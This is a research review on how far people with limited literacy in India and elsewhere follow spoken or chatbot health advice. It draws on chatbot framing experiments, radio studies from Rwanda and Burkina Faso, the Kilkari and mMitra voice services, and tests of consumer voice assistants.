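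The best evidence from India on whether health workers follow wrong advice comes from an experiment with written messages. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan pictures of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a health worker's question, and asked each ASHA whether she would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong, and each answer had one of four framings. The neutral version gave only the advice, while the others said what most ASHAs in the area do, told a story about one fellow ASHA, or cited the health department.

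One question was what to do when a mother wants a hospital birth and her family resists. The right answer was to keep counselling the family. In the wrong version of the story, a colleague from the same health centre had stopped counselling them once they objected.

The paper gives separate percentages for clear questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and for ambiguous ones like this one. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and combine both kinds of question.

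| Framing | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | −0.5 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 0.9 |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2.7 |

The ASHAs followed correct advice about equally often however it was framed, but they followed wrong advice in 34 of 36 cases when it came as a story and in 2 of 25 when it cited the health department. The differences between speech and text were small by comparison. The counts are low and each ASHA contributed four decisions, so the exact shares are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

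ASHAs also liked the story version best. In side-by-side comparisons, they chose it 53 times out of 61 and the health department version 11 times out of 61. A developer who chose a style based on users' preferences would have chosen the one that misled them most.

Sehgal and colleagues summarise the same experiment as showing that stories caused over-reliance in ambiguous cases, but the stories also misled ASHAs in clear ones. With stories, ASHAs followed 18 of 20 wrong answers in clear cases and all 16 in ambiguous cases. Across all four framings, they followed 37 of 63 wrong answers to clear questions and 37 of 60 to ambiguous ones, so ambiguity by itself made little difference.

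In interviews, ASHAs said that the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with what they had learned, while the friendly tone felt like a colleague agreeing with them. One ASHA saw an answer that wrongly advised against giving a measles-rubella vaccine later if it was missed at nine months. She had never heard of such a rule, but she took it for a new guideline because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice.

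Tone may be only part of the reason. ASHAs train on the health department's guidelines, so when a chatbot misquotes them, an ASHA can compare the quotation with what she learned. She has no way to contradict a story about a colleague, and the story may even be true, since some ASHAs surely do give up when a family resists. Wadhwa and colleagues allow that trusting such a story could be a reasonable extension of ASHAs' trust in real colleagues. On this reading, an official source protects people who already know the official advice. The mother in Bihar does not know the department's dosing table, so she might accept a wrong dose as easily from an official-sounding chatbot as from a friendly one.

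The researchers excluded ASHAs who had used a chatbot based on a language model, such as ASHABot. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025, *ASHABot*) built that WhatsApp assistant for ASHAs, with human experts supporting it. Months of using such a chatbot might make ASHAs more sceptical or more trusting.

The mock-ups had no sound, but health workers may well add it. Sehgal and colleagues had 20 ASHAs practise difficult conversations with a chatbot that played a woman unsure about family planning. Several suggested playing its audio to family members or asking it for clinical information, although the researchers had built it only for training. Playing the audio to a family would give the chatbot's words the ASHA's endorsement.

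### False stories as text, audio and video

Sundar and colleagues compared audio with text in a 2021 experiment on messaging apps in India. They showed each of 180 people around Delhi and Patna one false story in Hindi, as text, audio or video, on a researcher's phone. The story was about a factory that made rice out of plastic, a clothes seller whom villagers had declared a terrorist, or a politician who seemed to be drunk. Each person rated how believable it was from 1 to 7.

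| Average response | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 3.94 | 4.58 |
| Willingness to share with family (1 to 7) | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.37 |
| Said that the story was real | 33% | 48% | 58% |

Video's lead in credibility was reliable, but the small gap between audio and text could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). In the last row, audio's lead over text is about nine people, with about 60 in each group, and is not statistically significant. That lead may be why people sometimes cite the study as evidence that speech is more convincing than text.

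The study does not show that audio and text are equally believable. The 0.07-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus half a point, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 points like the one Gaiser and Utz found for false answers. All three stories were false, so the results cannot show whether the format affected how well people told true stories from false ones.

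Rural and urban participants did not differ in how credible they found the stories, and the formats had much the same effect on both. This result provides little evidence about limited literacy, because more than half of the participants had been to college, another 41% had secondary schooling, and under 2%, about three people, had only primary schooling. The researchers call the rural-urban split a crude proxy for other differences.

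Interest in the topic mattered more than where people lived. People with little interest in the story's subject found video the most believable, while those with a lot of interest found text and audio more believable. A parent asking about a sick child would be in the second group, but the researchers measured interest in a news item, which is very different from urgently needing an answer.

### When the machine mishears

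All of this evidence is about people using systems that work or seem to work. Speech recognition often fails in Maithili and Yoruba, and a caller who has repeated her question three times may not trust the assistant much.

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, name three harms: misrecognition of what people say, misalignment with how they speak and what they mean, and mistrust after repeated failures. They argue that developers create these harms through ordinary choices, such as treating a mixture of two languages as noise or answering in English when the software does not support the caller's variety. People then have to change how they speak to get any service at all. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure whether callers lost trust or hung up.

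The mistrust they describe and the self-blame Kapania and colleagues found are opposite reactions to the same event. A caller who asks about wheat and gets an answer about villages may conclude that the machine is useless and give up on a service that could have helped her. Or she may conclude that she spoke badly and try again more slowly, still trusting the machine's medical knowledge.

Users can learn only from mistakes that they notice. Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2020), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, put Amazon smart speakers in the homes of seven Americans aged 65 or over for three weeks. Participants liked the idea of reminders and timers but used them much less than expected, partly because they doubted that the device would work reliably if the power or internet failed. They kept asking it for information throughout the study,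 much of it about health, and more than half said they looked things up more often because the device was easy to use. Users soon notice when a reminder fails to sound, but they may never find out that an answer about a medicine was wrong.

Callers can also tell from an absurd reply that the assistant misheard their question. If a developer improves the speech recognition but not the medical answers, callers lose that warning and still get wrong doses.

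### Which studies measured reading

Studies of interfaces for people who do not read have mostly tested whether users can operate a service, not whether they believe what it tells them. Medhi Thies (2015) reviews this work, much of it from India, in which researchers replaced typing with speech, touch, pens or phone keypads. In 2009 Neil Patel and colleagues had 45 farmers in Gujarat, in western India, use a phone service either by speaking or by pressing keys. The farmers who pressed keys completed more tasks, and the advantage was larger among those who had not reached the eighth grade. In the same year, Sherwani and colleagues reported the opposite from Pakistan, where community health workers did better with a well-designed speech system than with keys. Workers who read poorly did worse than the others with both systems, so speech did not make up for limited literacy.

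| Study | Who took part | What the researchers recorded about them | Whether they had to accept or reject advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidwell and Siya | Villagers in South Africa | Whether they read and write | No |
| Sherwani and colleagues | Health workers in Pakistan | Literacy | No, they looked up information |
| Patel and colleagues | Farmers in Gujarat | Schooling | No, they completed tasks |
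| Sundar and colleagues | People around Delhi and Patna | Rural or urban home, schooling | No, they rated false stories |
| Okolo and colleagues | ASHAs | Schooling | No, they predicted what they would do |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | ASHAs | Schooling | Yes, in written mock-ups |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Older Americans | Schooling, use of technology | No |

Two of the studies recorded literacy, but only Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether people followed wrong advice, and they did not record literacy. They read their instructions aloud because the ASHAs differed in literacy, so some of the 61 probably found the mock-ups hard to read, but we cannot tell from the results whether these women followed more wrong advice. More educated ASHAs tended to follow less of it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Years of schooling are also a poor substitute for a literacy test,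 since a woman who left school after eight years may have forgotten most of her reading. Household health surveys in many countries already test literacy in less than a minute by asking people to read a sentence from a card.

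## What radio and recorded advice show about the authority of a voice

For about a century, radio has brought spoken advice to people who do not read, and some broadcasts have changed what large numbers of listeners did. Studies that separate the possible influences suggest that the voice alone accounts for little of this effect. Broadcasts can also influence listeners through radio's reach, months of repetition, and the backing of a trusted institution or a government.

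### Early claims about radio's power

In *The Psychology of Radio*, Cantril and Allport (1935) compared radio with live speeches, sound films and print. They concluded that listeners were more open to suggestion and readers more critical. Geipel and Keysar's experiments with riddles suggest the same.

Cantril and Allport also asked people which voices they liked. According to the trade newsletter Heinl Radio Business Letter (1935), most preferred men's voices, mainly because women "seemed to them affected and unnatural when they broadcast". Nearly all announcers at the time were men, so the preference may reflect habit more than any quality of the voices.

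Broadcasters had a commercial interest in the idea that speech works better than print. CBS's *Exact Measurements of the Spoken Word* (1936) collected 34 years of experiments on "the ear versus eye", with conclusions that consistently favoured the ear. The network called the booklet pure research, but CBS earned its money from advertisers who could have bought newspaper space instead.

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported a national panic. In *The Invasion from Mars*, Cantril (1940) wrote that at least a million people were frightened and that several thousand ran into the streets, drove away or phoned the police.

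Cantril's own figures do not show a mass panic. He estimated that six million people heard the play and that at least 1.2 million of them were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", so most may not have been. Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*, an interview with the media historian W. Joseph Campbell, points out that Cantril never defined the three words. An excited listener may have been enjoying the play.

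The audience may also have been smaller than Cantril thought. Snopes' *War of the Worlds* cites a ratings survey in which only 2% of respondents were listening to Welles. According to Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated ‘War of the Worlds’ panic*, the historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was a threatening competitor. CBS had its own reasons to play down the panic, so its finding that listeners took the play as a prank also needs some caution.

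Some people were frightened, though, for reasons that had little to do with Welles's voice. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* explains that real bulletins had interrupted programmes during the European war scare a few weeks earlier. Welles copied those bulletins, and listeners who believed the play trusted a familiar format and a network that normally told them the truth.

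Listeners could also check what they heard, and some turned the dial and found ordinary programmes on other stations. Phone lines jammed in New York and a few other cities, and many of the callers may have been looking for confirmation. The mother in Bihar cannot change stations to check whether an assistant has given her the wrong dose.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Roméo Dallaire commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, when Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. He later described radio there as "akin to the voice of God". He was referring above all to RTLM, a popular station that Hutu hardliners had founded in 1993. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Most people in the countryside got their news only from radio, because few read newspapers.

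Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. A hill can block an FM signal in one village but not in the next. He used the positions and power of RTLM's two transmitters to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station. He then compared villages in the same commune, a district of about ten villages, after adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Whether a hill blocked the signal should have been unrelated to people's willingness to kill. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each village.

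The estimates imply that full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62% to 69%, compared with no reception. Few villages had full reception, so the effect on the whole country was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of 510,000 prosecutions, or 10%, to the station. The share was 29% of prosecutions for organised militia violence and 6.5% of those for violence by other civilians.

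Most of RTLM's effect on militias was indirect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes roughly 22,000 militia prosecutions to the station, about 16,000 of which resulted from reception in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over some local hardliners, who then went from place to place recruiting others. These recruits were persuaded in person, and many may never have heard the station.

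Several findings suggest that the content and the power behind it mattered more than the medium. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, made no detectable difference to prosecutions. Like RTLM, it broadcast speech, but its propaganda was much less extreme and listeners distrusted its news. RTLM had overtaken the stilted state station partly through humour and style, according to Dissent's *Echoes of Violence*. A lively presenter can draw a larger audience without making any one listener more obedient.

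RTLM listeners also had reasons to comply other than believing the presenters. The broadcasts made it clear that the authorities would not punish killing or looting, and that Hutus who refused to take part would be treated as accomplices of the enemy. This threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Callers who ignore a health assistant's advice face no such threat from it.

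The effect of RTLM was weaker where more people had been to school. When the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was one standard deviation higher (six percentage points), the effect of full reception on violence was about 50% smaller. Literacy rates gave similar results. This is some of the best evidence that a spoken message has more influence where fewer people read, but it compares communes rather than individuals. The difference may also come from access to other sources rather than better judgment of the broadcasts, since people who could read were able to compare the radio with newspapers, including at least 30 independent ones.

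#### Critics of the estimate

Straus is the most prominent critic of the idea that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, condensed from a 2007 article, argues against it partly on the basis of geography and timing. The killing happened nationwide, but the radio station RTLM probably did not reach the whole country. Straus compared four possible broadcast ranges with the dates when violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes, and none of the ranges matched the dates well.

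Straus's test came before Yanagizawa-Drott's reception map, which conflicts with an important assumption in one of his four models, that mountainous areas had poor reception. Under that assumption, the early violence in the mountainous north-west seemed to count against radio. But according to Yanagizawa-Drott's data, RTLM's main transmitter stood on a mountain in the north-west, and coverage was better in the north.

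Straus's interviews with 210 convicted perpetrators are harder to answer, because most of them said that local people, not radio, had mobilised them. Straus concludes that the broadcasts had a real but marginal effect, prompting some attacks in and around the capital and encouraging existing hardliners. An effect of 10%, much of it through recruiters, is compatible with that conclusion.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that village reception is a poor measure of who listened. Yanagizawa-Drott's map implies that about 20% of the population had reception, but 34% of households owned a radio. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at work, and may have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to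 tell people what he had heard.

Danning also tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's model predicted violence without reception. Given two villages at random, the full model picked the one with more violence 64.4% of the time, and the model without reception did so 64.5% of the time. This weakens confidence in the estimate but does not refute it, because a cause that accounts for a tenth of an outcome may add little to predictions when many other things vary between villages. If reception was a poor measure of listening but its errors were random, the true effect would tend to be larger than the estimate. It would be more serious if the errors were not random, for example because people chose where to live according to the same terrain that blocked the signal.

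### A radio drama against deference

In 2004 a Dutch organisation began broadcasting the radio soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") in Rwanda. It tells the story of two communities that power-hungry leaders set against each other, and of a couple, one from each side, who defy those leaders. Its makers wanted to discourage blind obedience. In *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, Paluck and Green tested it in 14 communities, with about 40 adults in each. They paired similar communities and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health and HIV. People listened for a year in groups, as Rwandans often do because radios and batteries are expensive.

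*Musekeweya* changed few of its listeners' personal beliefs. In a companion paper in 2009, Paluck reported that it changed their ideas of what other people consider normal and desirable, but not their beliefs about the causes of violence. Listeners also became more willing to voice disagreement with their peers and less likely to leave local problems to officials.

At the end of the study, the researchers gave each community a stereo and recordings of the programme to share, and watched how people decided who should look after the equipment. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand it to a local official. Groups that had heard *Musekeweya* were more likely to argue about the decision and take joint responsibility.

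Both groups heard actors' voices for a year, so the difference between them came from the story. Spoken drama can therefore make people less deferential. The result also suggests that people's behaviour can depend on what they think their neighbours would accept, and that a programme everyone hears together can change what they think. The mother in Bihar can't tell from a private phone call what her neighbours have heard.

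The experiment has limits as a guide to radio in general. It included only seven communities in each group. Listeners could discuss the drama with one another, so the effect of hearing it is hard to separate from the effect of talking about it. The government's official aim of replacing "passive obedience" with open debate may also have made disagreement feel safer.

### Two campaigns in Burkina Faso

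Radio health advice in Burkina Faso, where most rural adults could not read at the time, is closer to the advice that voice assistants give. *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) compared seven rural areas that received a radio campaign for 35 months with seven that did not. Local stations broadcast one-minute messages about ten times a day, along with longer interactive programmes, and encouraged parents to take sick children to a health centre.

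In the first year of the radio campaign, consultations for children under five rose 35% more in the campaign areas than in the others, and more women had antenatal check-ups and gave birth in health facilities. But the campaign had no detectable effect on child deaths. Deaths fell sharply in both groups, which made any difference harder to find, and the margin of error ran from an 18% reduction to a 22% increase. In *Modelling the effect of a mass radio campaign on child mortality*, Murray, Head and colleagues used the extra consultations to estimate that the campaign cut deaths by an average of 7.1% a year. That estimate is within the margin of error, but it comes from a model that assumes the extra visits led to effective treatment.

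The campaign relied on heavy repetition and sent parents to a health worker who could examine the child. If a message was slightly wrong or a parent misunderstood it, the health worker could correct the mistake. An assistant that tells a mother what dose to give her child, without sending her to a health worker, removes that safeguard even if it is no more persuasive than the radio was.

In the second trial, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026, *Mass Media and Contraception Use*) gave radios to 1,600 women who had no access to mass media. Half lived in areas where local stations ran an intensive family-planning campaign for two and a half years, and the rest lived where stations carried only their usual programmes. This allowed the trial to separate the effect of having a radio from the effect of the campaign.

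| Effect of receiving a radio | Usual programmes | Family-planning campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception use, relative change | −14% | +16% |
| Contraception use, change in percentage points (earlier version) | −5.2 | +5.9 |

The percentage-point figures come from an earlier version of the study, *The media or the message?*, which reports p-values of 0.039 and 0.046, so neither effect is certain. Still, the two effects went in opposite directions. Women who heard the usual programmes used less contraception and their views on gender became more traditional, even though family planning was not the programmes' subject. This suggests that they were not simply doing what a voice on the radio recommended. The campaign also reduced births by 9%.

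Glennerster and colleagues found that the campaign worked mainly by reducing belief in misinformation rather than changing women's attitudes or preferences. *Musekeweya*, by contrast, changed norms and behaviour but few beliefs. The difference may lie in the type of belief. A presenter can correct a rumour about a contraceptive's side effects with a few facts, but a view about why neighbours attack one another is harder to change.

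These women had not used mass media before, so they are the closest match among the radio studies to first-time callers with limited literacy. Their experience suggests that people with little exposure to media can learn from accurate spoken information, but it does not show whether these women would have noticed if the campaign had been wrong.

### The same tips from scientists and farmers

The best test of whose voice carries authority is *Power to the Peers* (Patel, Savani and colleagues, 2012), a study with users of Avaaj Otalo, a phone-based voice forum for farmers in Gujarat. Two retired professors and two farmers each recorded the same seven tips, on subjects such as pests, soil testing and vaccinating animals. Each speaker gave his name, then his university or his village.

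The system then phoned 277 farmers every two days with a new tip from one of the speakers. Each call described only the problem or the general idea. Farmers had to phone another number at their own expense to hear the details, such as which pesticide to use and how much. Patel and colleagues had expected more farmers to call that number after hearing a scientist.

| | Farmers' voices | Scientists' voices |
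|---|---|---|
| Calls heard through | 667 | 649 |
| Follow-up calls | 72 (10.8%) | 53 (8.2%) |
| Interviewees who preferred this source | 19% | 42% |
| Interviewees who remembered something about a speaker | 26% | 13% |

Farmers called back more often after hearing another farmer than after hearing a scientist, and the difference was statistically significant. But in interviews with 34 of them afterwards, more said they preferred scientists than farmers, and 39% had no preference or liked both. Patel and colleagues suggest that the farmers gave the answer that seemed more respectable, especially to interviewers they probably saw as authorities. Asking people whom they trust may therefore overstate how far they defer to experts.

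Some interviewees said that farmers were easier to understand because scientists "speak differently". The scripts were identical, so these interviewees must have been reacting to the accents, the delivery or the titles. This fits the laboratory finding that the speaker affects how people receive a message. An assistant's developer therefore cannot judge from the text alone how clear an answer will seem.

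Farmers with eight or more years of schooling were much more likely to call back when the advice came from a farmer than when it came from a scientist. Those with less schooling responded equally to both. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant, but there is no sign that less-educated farmers were more impressed by a scientist's title. One participant who could not read asked other people to type the numbers and marked his contacts with symbols so he could recognise them.

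A farmer who called back did not necessarily follow the advice. He might have called out of curiosity, or because he doubted that another farmer knew the answer. Of those interviewed, 44% said that cost affected their decision. PxD's *Customized Advisory Services in India* (2025) reports a trial of a phone advice service for rice farmers in Odisha, which found that people who used a service less could still gain more from it, so interest in a message is a poor guide to its effect.

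All seven tips were accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether farmers would have followed bad advice more readily from a fellow farmer than from a scientist. Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment with health workers did include wrong advice, and the workers followed nearly all of it when it was told as a story about a colleague. Together, the experiments suggest that an assistant with a friendly local voice might attract more callers and also mislead more of them.

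Trust can also grow with use. Development Outlook's *Trusting Technology* (2014), a field note on Avaaj Otalo, describes farmers who had relied on experience, dealers and neighbours but seemed to depend more on the service's recorded calls over time. If the advice was good, their growing reliance is not evidence of blind deference.

### From a broadcast to a private answer

A voice assistant differs from a radio in ways that could make callers more or less likely to follow a wrong answer. None of these studies compared the two directly, so the last column below is a prediction.

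| | Radio | Voice assistant | Likely effect on following wrong advice from an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Often a group | Usually one caller | More for factual errors, less for actions that depend on neighbours |
| Correction | Anyone listening can object | Nobody else hears the answer | More |
| Timing | The station's schedule | When the caller needs help | More |
| Content | The same for everyone | A reply to the caller's question | More |
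| Repetition | Often many times a day | Usually once | Less |
| Follow-up | Rare | The caller can ask again | Less, if she notices a problem |
| Power | Sometimes the state's | Usually none | Less |

A group can make its members more or less likely to act on a message. In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM had little effect on militia violence in villages where only a small area had reception, but violence rose sharply once most of a village could hear it. One possible reason is that people were more willing to join in when they knew that others had heard the same message. This would matter little for a dose of syrup, which a mother can give without anyone's cooperation. But if she listens alone, she has no neighbour with her who might say that the dose sounds too high.

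Public broadcasts are also easier to correct. A doctor who hears a dangerous mistake on the radio can phone the station, and a rival station can broadcast the right information. Rival stations are not enough if listeners distrust them, and Rwandans could also receive the BBC and the rebels' own station. But rivals at least have a chance to respond, whereas an assistant could give the same wrong answer to thousands of callers without any of them finding out about the others. Once someone notices the error, however, a service that records its calls could phone everyone who received the wrong answer, while a radio station has no list of its listeners.

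Callers choose when to ask for advice, so radio's modest average effects may understate how readily they would act on it. Suppose a broadcast about dehydration reaches 1,000 households, 20 of which have a child with diarrhoea that week, and ten of those follow the advice. That is only 1% of the audience, but half of the households that needed the advice. Nearly everyone who phones an assistant about diarrhoea is in the same position as those 20 households.

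When a mother asks a voice assistant about her sick child, the reply may seem to take account of that child, which a radio broadcast cannot do. She might assume that the assistant considered the child's age and weight even if she never mentioned them. A language model may also come to agree with her view of the illness, whereas a presenter reading a script cannot hear her. If the advice is wrong but matches what she already believes, she has little reason to ask anyone else.

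Repetition and the backing of an army, government or recruiter did the most to make radio effective in these studies. A voice assistant doesn't repeat a message ten times a day for three years, and it usually has no such backing. It could gain that backing if a health department puts its name on the service or if health workers play the answers aloud to families.

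## What evaluations of voice-based health services measured

Most evaluations of health services that speak to people or answer their questions measured whether people listened and whether their habits changed, and few recorded what people did with wrong advice. A 2018 experiment came closest to testing this with voice assistants, but its participants were English speakers in Boston who read well.

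### The Kilkari trial

The largest trial tested Kilkari, a service that phones families once a week from the fourth month of pregnancy until the child's first birthday. It combines repetition and government backing, two of the things that made radio effective. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, developed it in Bihar, and by April 2019 it had reached over 10 million subscribers in 13 Indian states. In each call, a fictional Dr Anita says she is calling from a Government of India service and talks for just over a minute about a subject such as vaccination or contraception.

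*The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* (LeFevre, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 5,095 pregnant women in four districts of Madhya Pradesh, India, who all spoke Hindi and could use a phone during the day. The researchers randomly chose 2,695 to receive the calls and surveyed both groups after the children turned one. Just over half of the women could read a sentence, but only 30% could open and read a text message, so a written service would have reached far fewer of them directly.

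| Outcome | Kilkari calls | No calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only breast milk for six months (main outcome) | 10.8% | 10.4% | 0.64 |
| Used reversible modern contraception since the birth | 33.7% | 30.0% | 0.007 |
| Either partner sterilised since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% | 0.016 |
| Breastfed immediately after the birth | 68.3% | 71.7% | 0.027 |
| Child had the vaccines due at 10 weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | 0.048 |
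| Child fully vaccinated at 12 months | 41.7% | 40.5% | 0.53 |

The calls did not change the main outcome. Couples who received them used more condoms and other reversible methods, but about 69% of both groups used some form of family planning. The calls therefore seem to have changed which method people chose rather than how many used one.

The smaller effects could be due to chance. LeFevre and colleagues compared the groups on about 125 outcomes and found nine differences with p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about six. The result for contraception deserves more weight because the researchers had named it as an outcome in their published protocol.

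On average, 65% of subscribers heard at least half of the content of the calls they answered, and 31% heard more than three-quarters. But 44% of the women changed their SIM cards during the trial and stopped receiving calls. The system needed an average of seven attempts to reach the poorest subscribers and four to reach better-off ones. Its records show that a phone played the message, but they don't identify who was holding the phone.

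### What listeners made of Dr Anita

For *Another voice in the crowd* (Scott, Ummer and colleagues, 2021), researchers visited 29 of the women whose phones had played a medium to very high share of the calls. Thirteen of the women could not read a full sentence. The researchers also interviewed husbands, mothers-in-law and other relatives.

The woman was the main listener in only about a third of the households. In another third, her husband was, because the number belonged to his phone, and in most of the rest they both listened. One woman's calls went to her father-in-law, who lived in another house and never mentioned them. Couples rarely discussed the content of the calls. A trial that counts every answered call as advice to the mother would therefore overstate how much advice she received.

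Most people said they trusted the calls, even though few had noticed that the service came from the government. But nearly all the families had given their babies water, sweets or *ghutti*, a traditional paste of ingredients such as nuts and dates, before the age of six months, although Dr Anita had told them not to. Many thought the advice to give only breast milk meant that breast milk should be the main food, and believed they were following it.

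Some people remembered the opposite of what they had heard. When the researchers played one family the message warning against *ghutti*, the mother-in-law said immediately afterwards that the doctor had recommended it. Another woman first remembered the warning correctly, but a few minutes later said that Dr Anita encouraged *ghutti*. A listener can therefore hear correct advice from a service and come away believing that a doctor recommended the opposite.

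Scott and colleagues found that people retained the messages that matched what they already did and overlooked the others. A family would therefore probably ignore wrong advice that went against everything they knew, but this tendency would not protect them from a wrong answer that agreed with the grandmother. A false message that babies need a little water in hot weather would probably have met less resistance in these homes than Dr Anita's correct one.

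Women who understood the advice could not always follow it. One told her mother-in-law about the advice on *ghutti* and was overruled. She explained that "whatever the elders will say we follow that only."

### Schooling and access to a phone

The women who might gain most from spoken advice are the hardest to reach by phone. *Dialing into health*, a 2026 study from Uttar Pradesh, cites national survey data showing that only about half of Indian women aged 15 to 49 own and use a mobile phone. Using an earlier survey, Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021) found in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours* that women with higher education and women with no schooling differed by 14 percentage points in household phone ownership but by 55 points in their own access to a phone.

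In the Kilkari trial, women without schooling were also less likely to hear at least half of the content. It is unclear whether the calls helped them more or less than other women. LeFevre and colleagues found that the gap in children's vaccination at 12 months between women who had heard the relevant messages and women who had not was 15.2 points among those with no schooling, 9.9 among those who had finished primary school and 1.4 among those with more education. Mohan and colleagues, who defined exposure differently and looked at a range of health habits, concluded that the calls seemed to benefit the better-educated women among the poor, and that education may help people use the advice.

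Neither comparison is randomised. Women who kept the same SIM card, and so went on receiving calls, tended to be richer and better educated. A woman without schooling who heard most of the calls may have had a more reliable phone and a more supportive family than one who did not, and either could explain why her child had more vaccinations. Comparing all the women assigned to receive calls with all those who were not would avoid this problem. But the trial included only 560 women without schooling, so among them it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

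### mMitra

mMitra is a similar service for women in the slums of Mumbai. It sends recorded messages of about two minutes in Hindi or Marathi, usually twice a week. Medical societies helped to prepare the 145 messages, and the developers tested them with local focus groups. *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care* describes the premise: women who receive interesting, easily understood messages at the right stage will be motivated to follow them.

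*Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 2,016 pregnant women. Researchers assigned the first three of every four women to receive the calls and the fourth to a comparison group. After the births, they compared the groups on 22 health practices. Women who received the calls did better on four: having a tetanus injection, seeing a doctor about bleeding, saving money for the delivery and giving birth in hospital. They did worse on resting during pregnancy and having a skilled attendant at home births.

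The results are less reliable than Kilkari's. The women were not randomly assigned to groups, and the researchers excluded those in the first group who said they had never received a call. Women who answer health calls may also be more likely to go to hospital. The researchers had hoped to measure anaemia, but only about a third of the women who received the calls had a blood result on their health cards, and fewer of the others did.

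Self-reports were a problem in both evaluations. In Mumbai, 96% of women said they had received a tetanus injection, but only 25% of the cards recorded one. Clinics often fill in cards badly, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two. In Madhya Pradesh, an earlier government survey had found that 58% of babies under six months received only breast milk. When LeFevre and colleagues also asked mothers about specific items such as water, honey and tea, the figure fell to about 11%. An evaluation that phones people to ask whether they followed the advice could have the same problem.

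Women who received mMitra's calls changed some of their practices, but they did better than women who did not on only one measure of knowledge. Murthy and colleagues suggest that voice messages may make women more inclined to act on information even when they do not learn much more. If so, that would be a concern for voice assistants, because people who act on advice without learning the reason for it have little basis for judging it. However, the knowledge questions did not match the messages closely, and differences between the two groups could also explain the pattern.

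mMitra's listening figures come from the women themselves. Of those who reported receiving the calls, 79% said that they often or always listened to the whole message, and 61% had discussed the content with a mother-in-law. A woman who missed a call could ring back free of charge within two days to hear that message, though only 29% knew this.

The evaluations of Kilkari and mMitra cannot show whether listeners notice errors, because all of the messages were correct as far as their makers knew. They can give some idea of under-reliance but none of over-reliance. Even the figure for under-reliance is ambiguous, because a mother who gave her baby water may have rejected the advice not to, misunderstood it or never heard it.

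### Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, studied what people would do after asking an assistant about a medical problem. In a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston, 54 adults each read a medical problem, handed back the description, and questioned an assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. They then said what they would do. In one problem, a friend at dinner has difficulty breathing and her face looks puffy. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each proposed action could cause.

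People proposed an action in 168 of 394 attempts. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

| | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 129 | 129 | 136 |
| Ended in a proposed action | 100 | 57 | 11 |
| Potentially harmful actions | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| Harmful share of proposed actions | 27% | 35% | 18% |
| Median trust (1 to 7) | 6 | 4 | 1 |

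Alexa led to the fewest harmful actions, mainly because it hardly ever gave a usable answer. People trusted Siri most, yet it accounted for more than half of the harmful actions. Siri ran on a tablet, and people said they trusted it partly because they could see how it had transcribed their question and choose among web pages. Some liked being able to pick the page that best fitted what they already thought.

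These assistants are now obsolete, but people may still make the same kinds of mistakes. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. The assistant had given incorrect information in only ten of them. More often, it gave part of the answer or correctly answered an incomplete question. One person had to decide whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a blood thinner. They asked Alexa to define each word, got two accurate definitions and concluded that the combination was safe. Another told Siri about a man who had clutched his chest and collapsed. When Siri misheard, they asked what to do "if a guy falls down" and got advice about falls.

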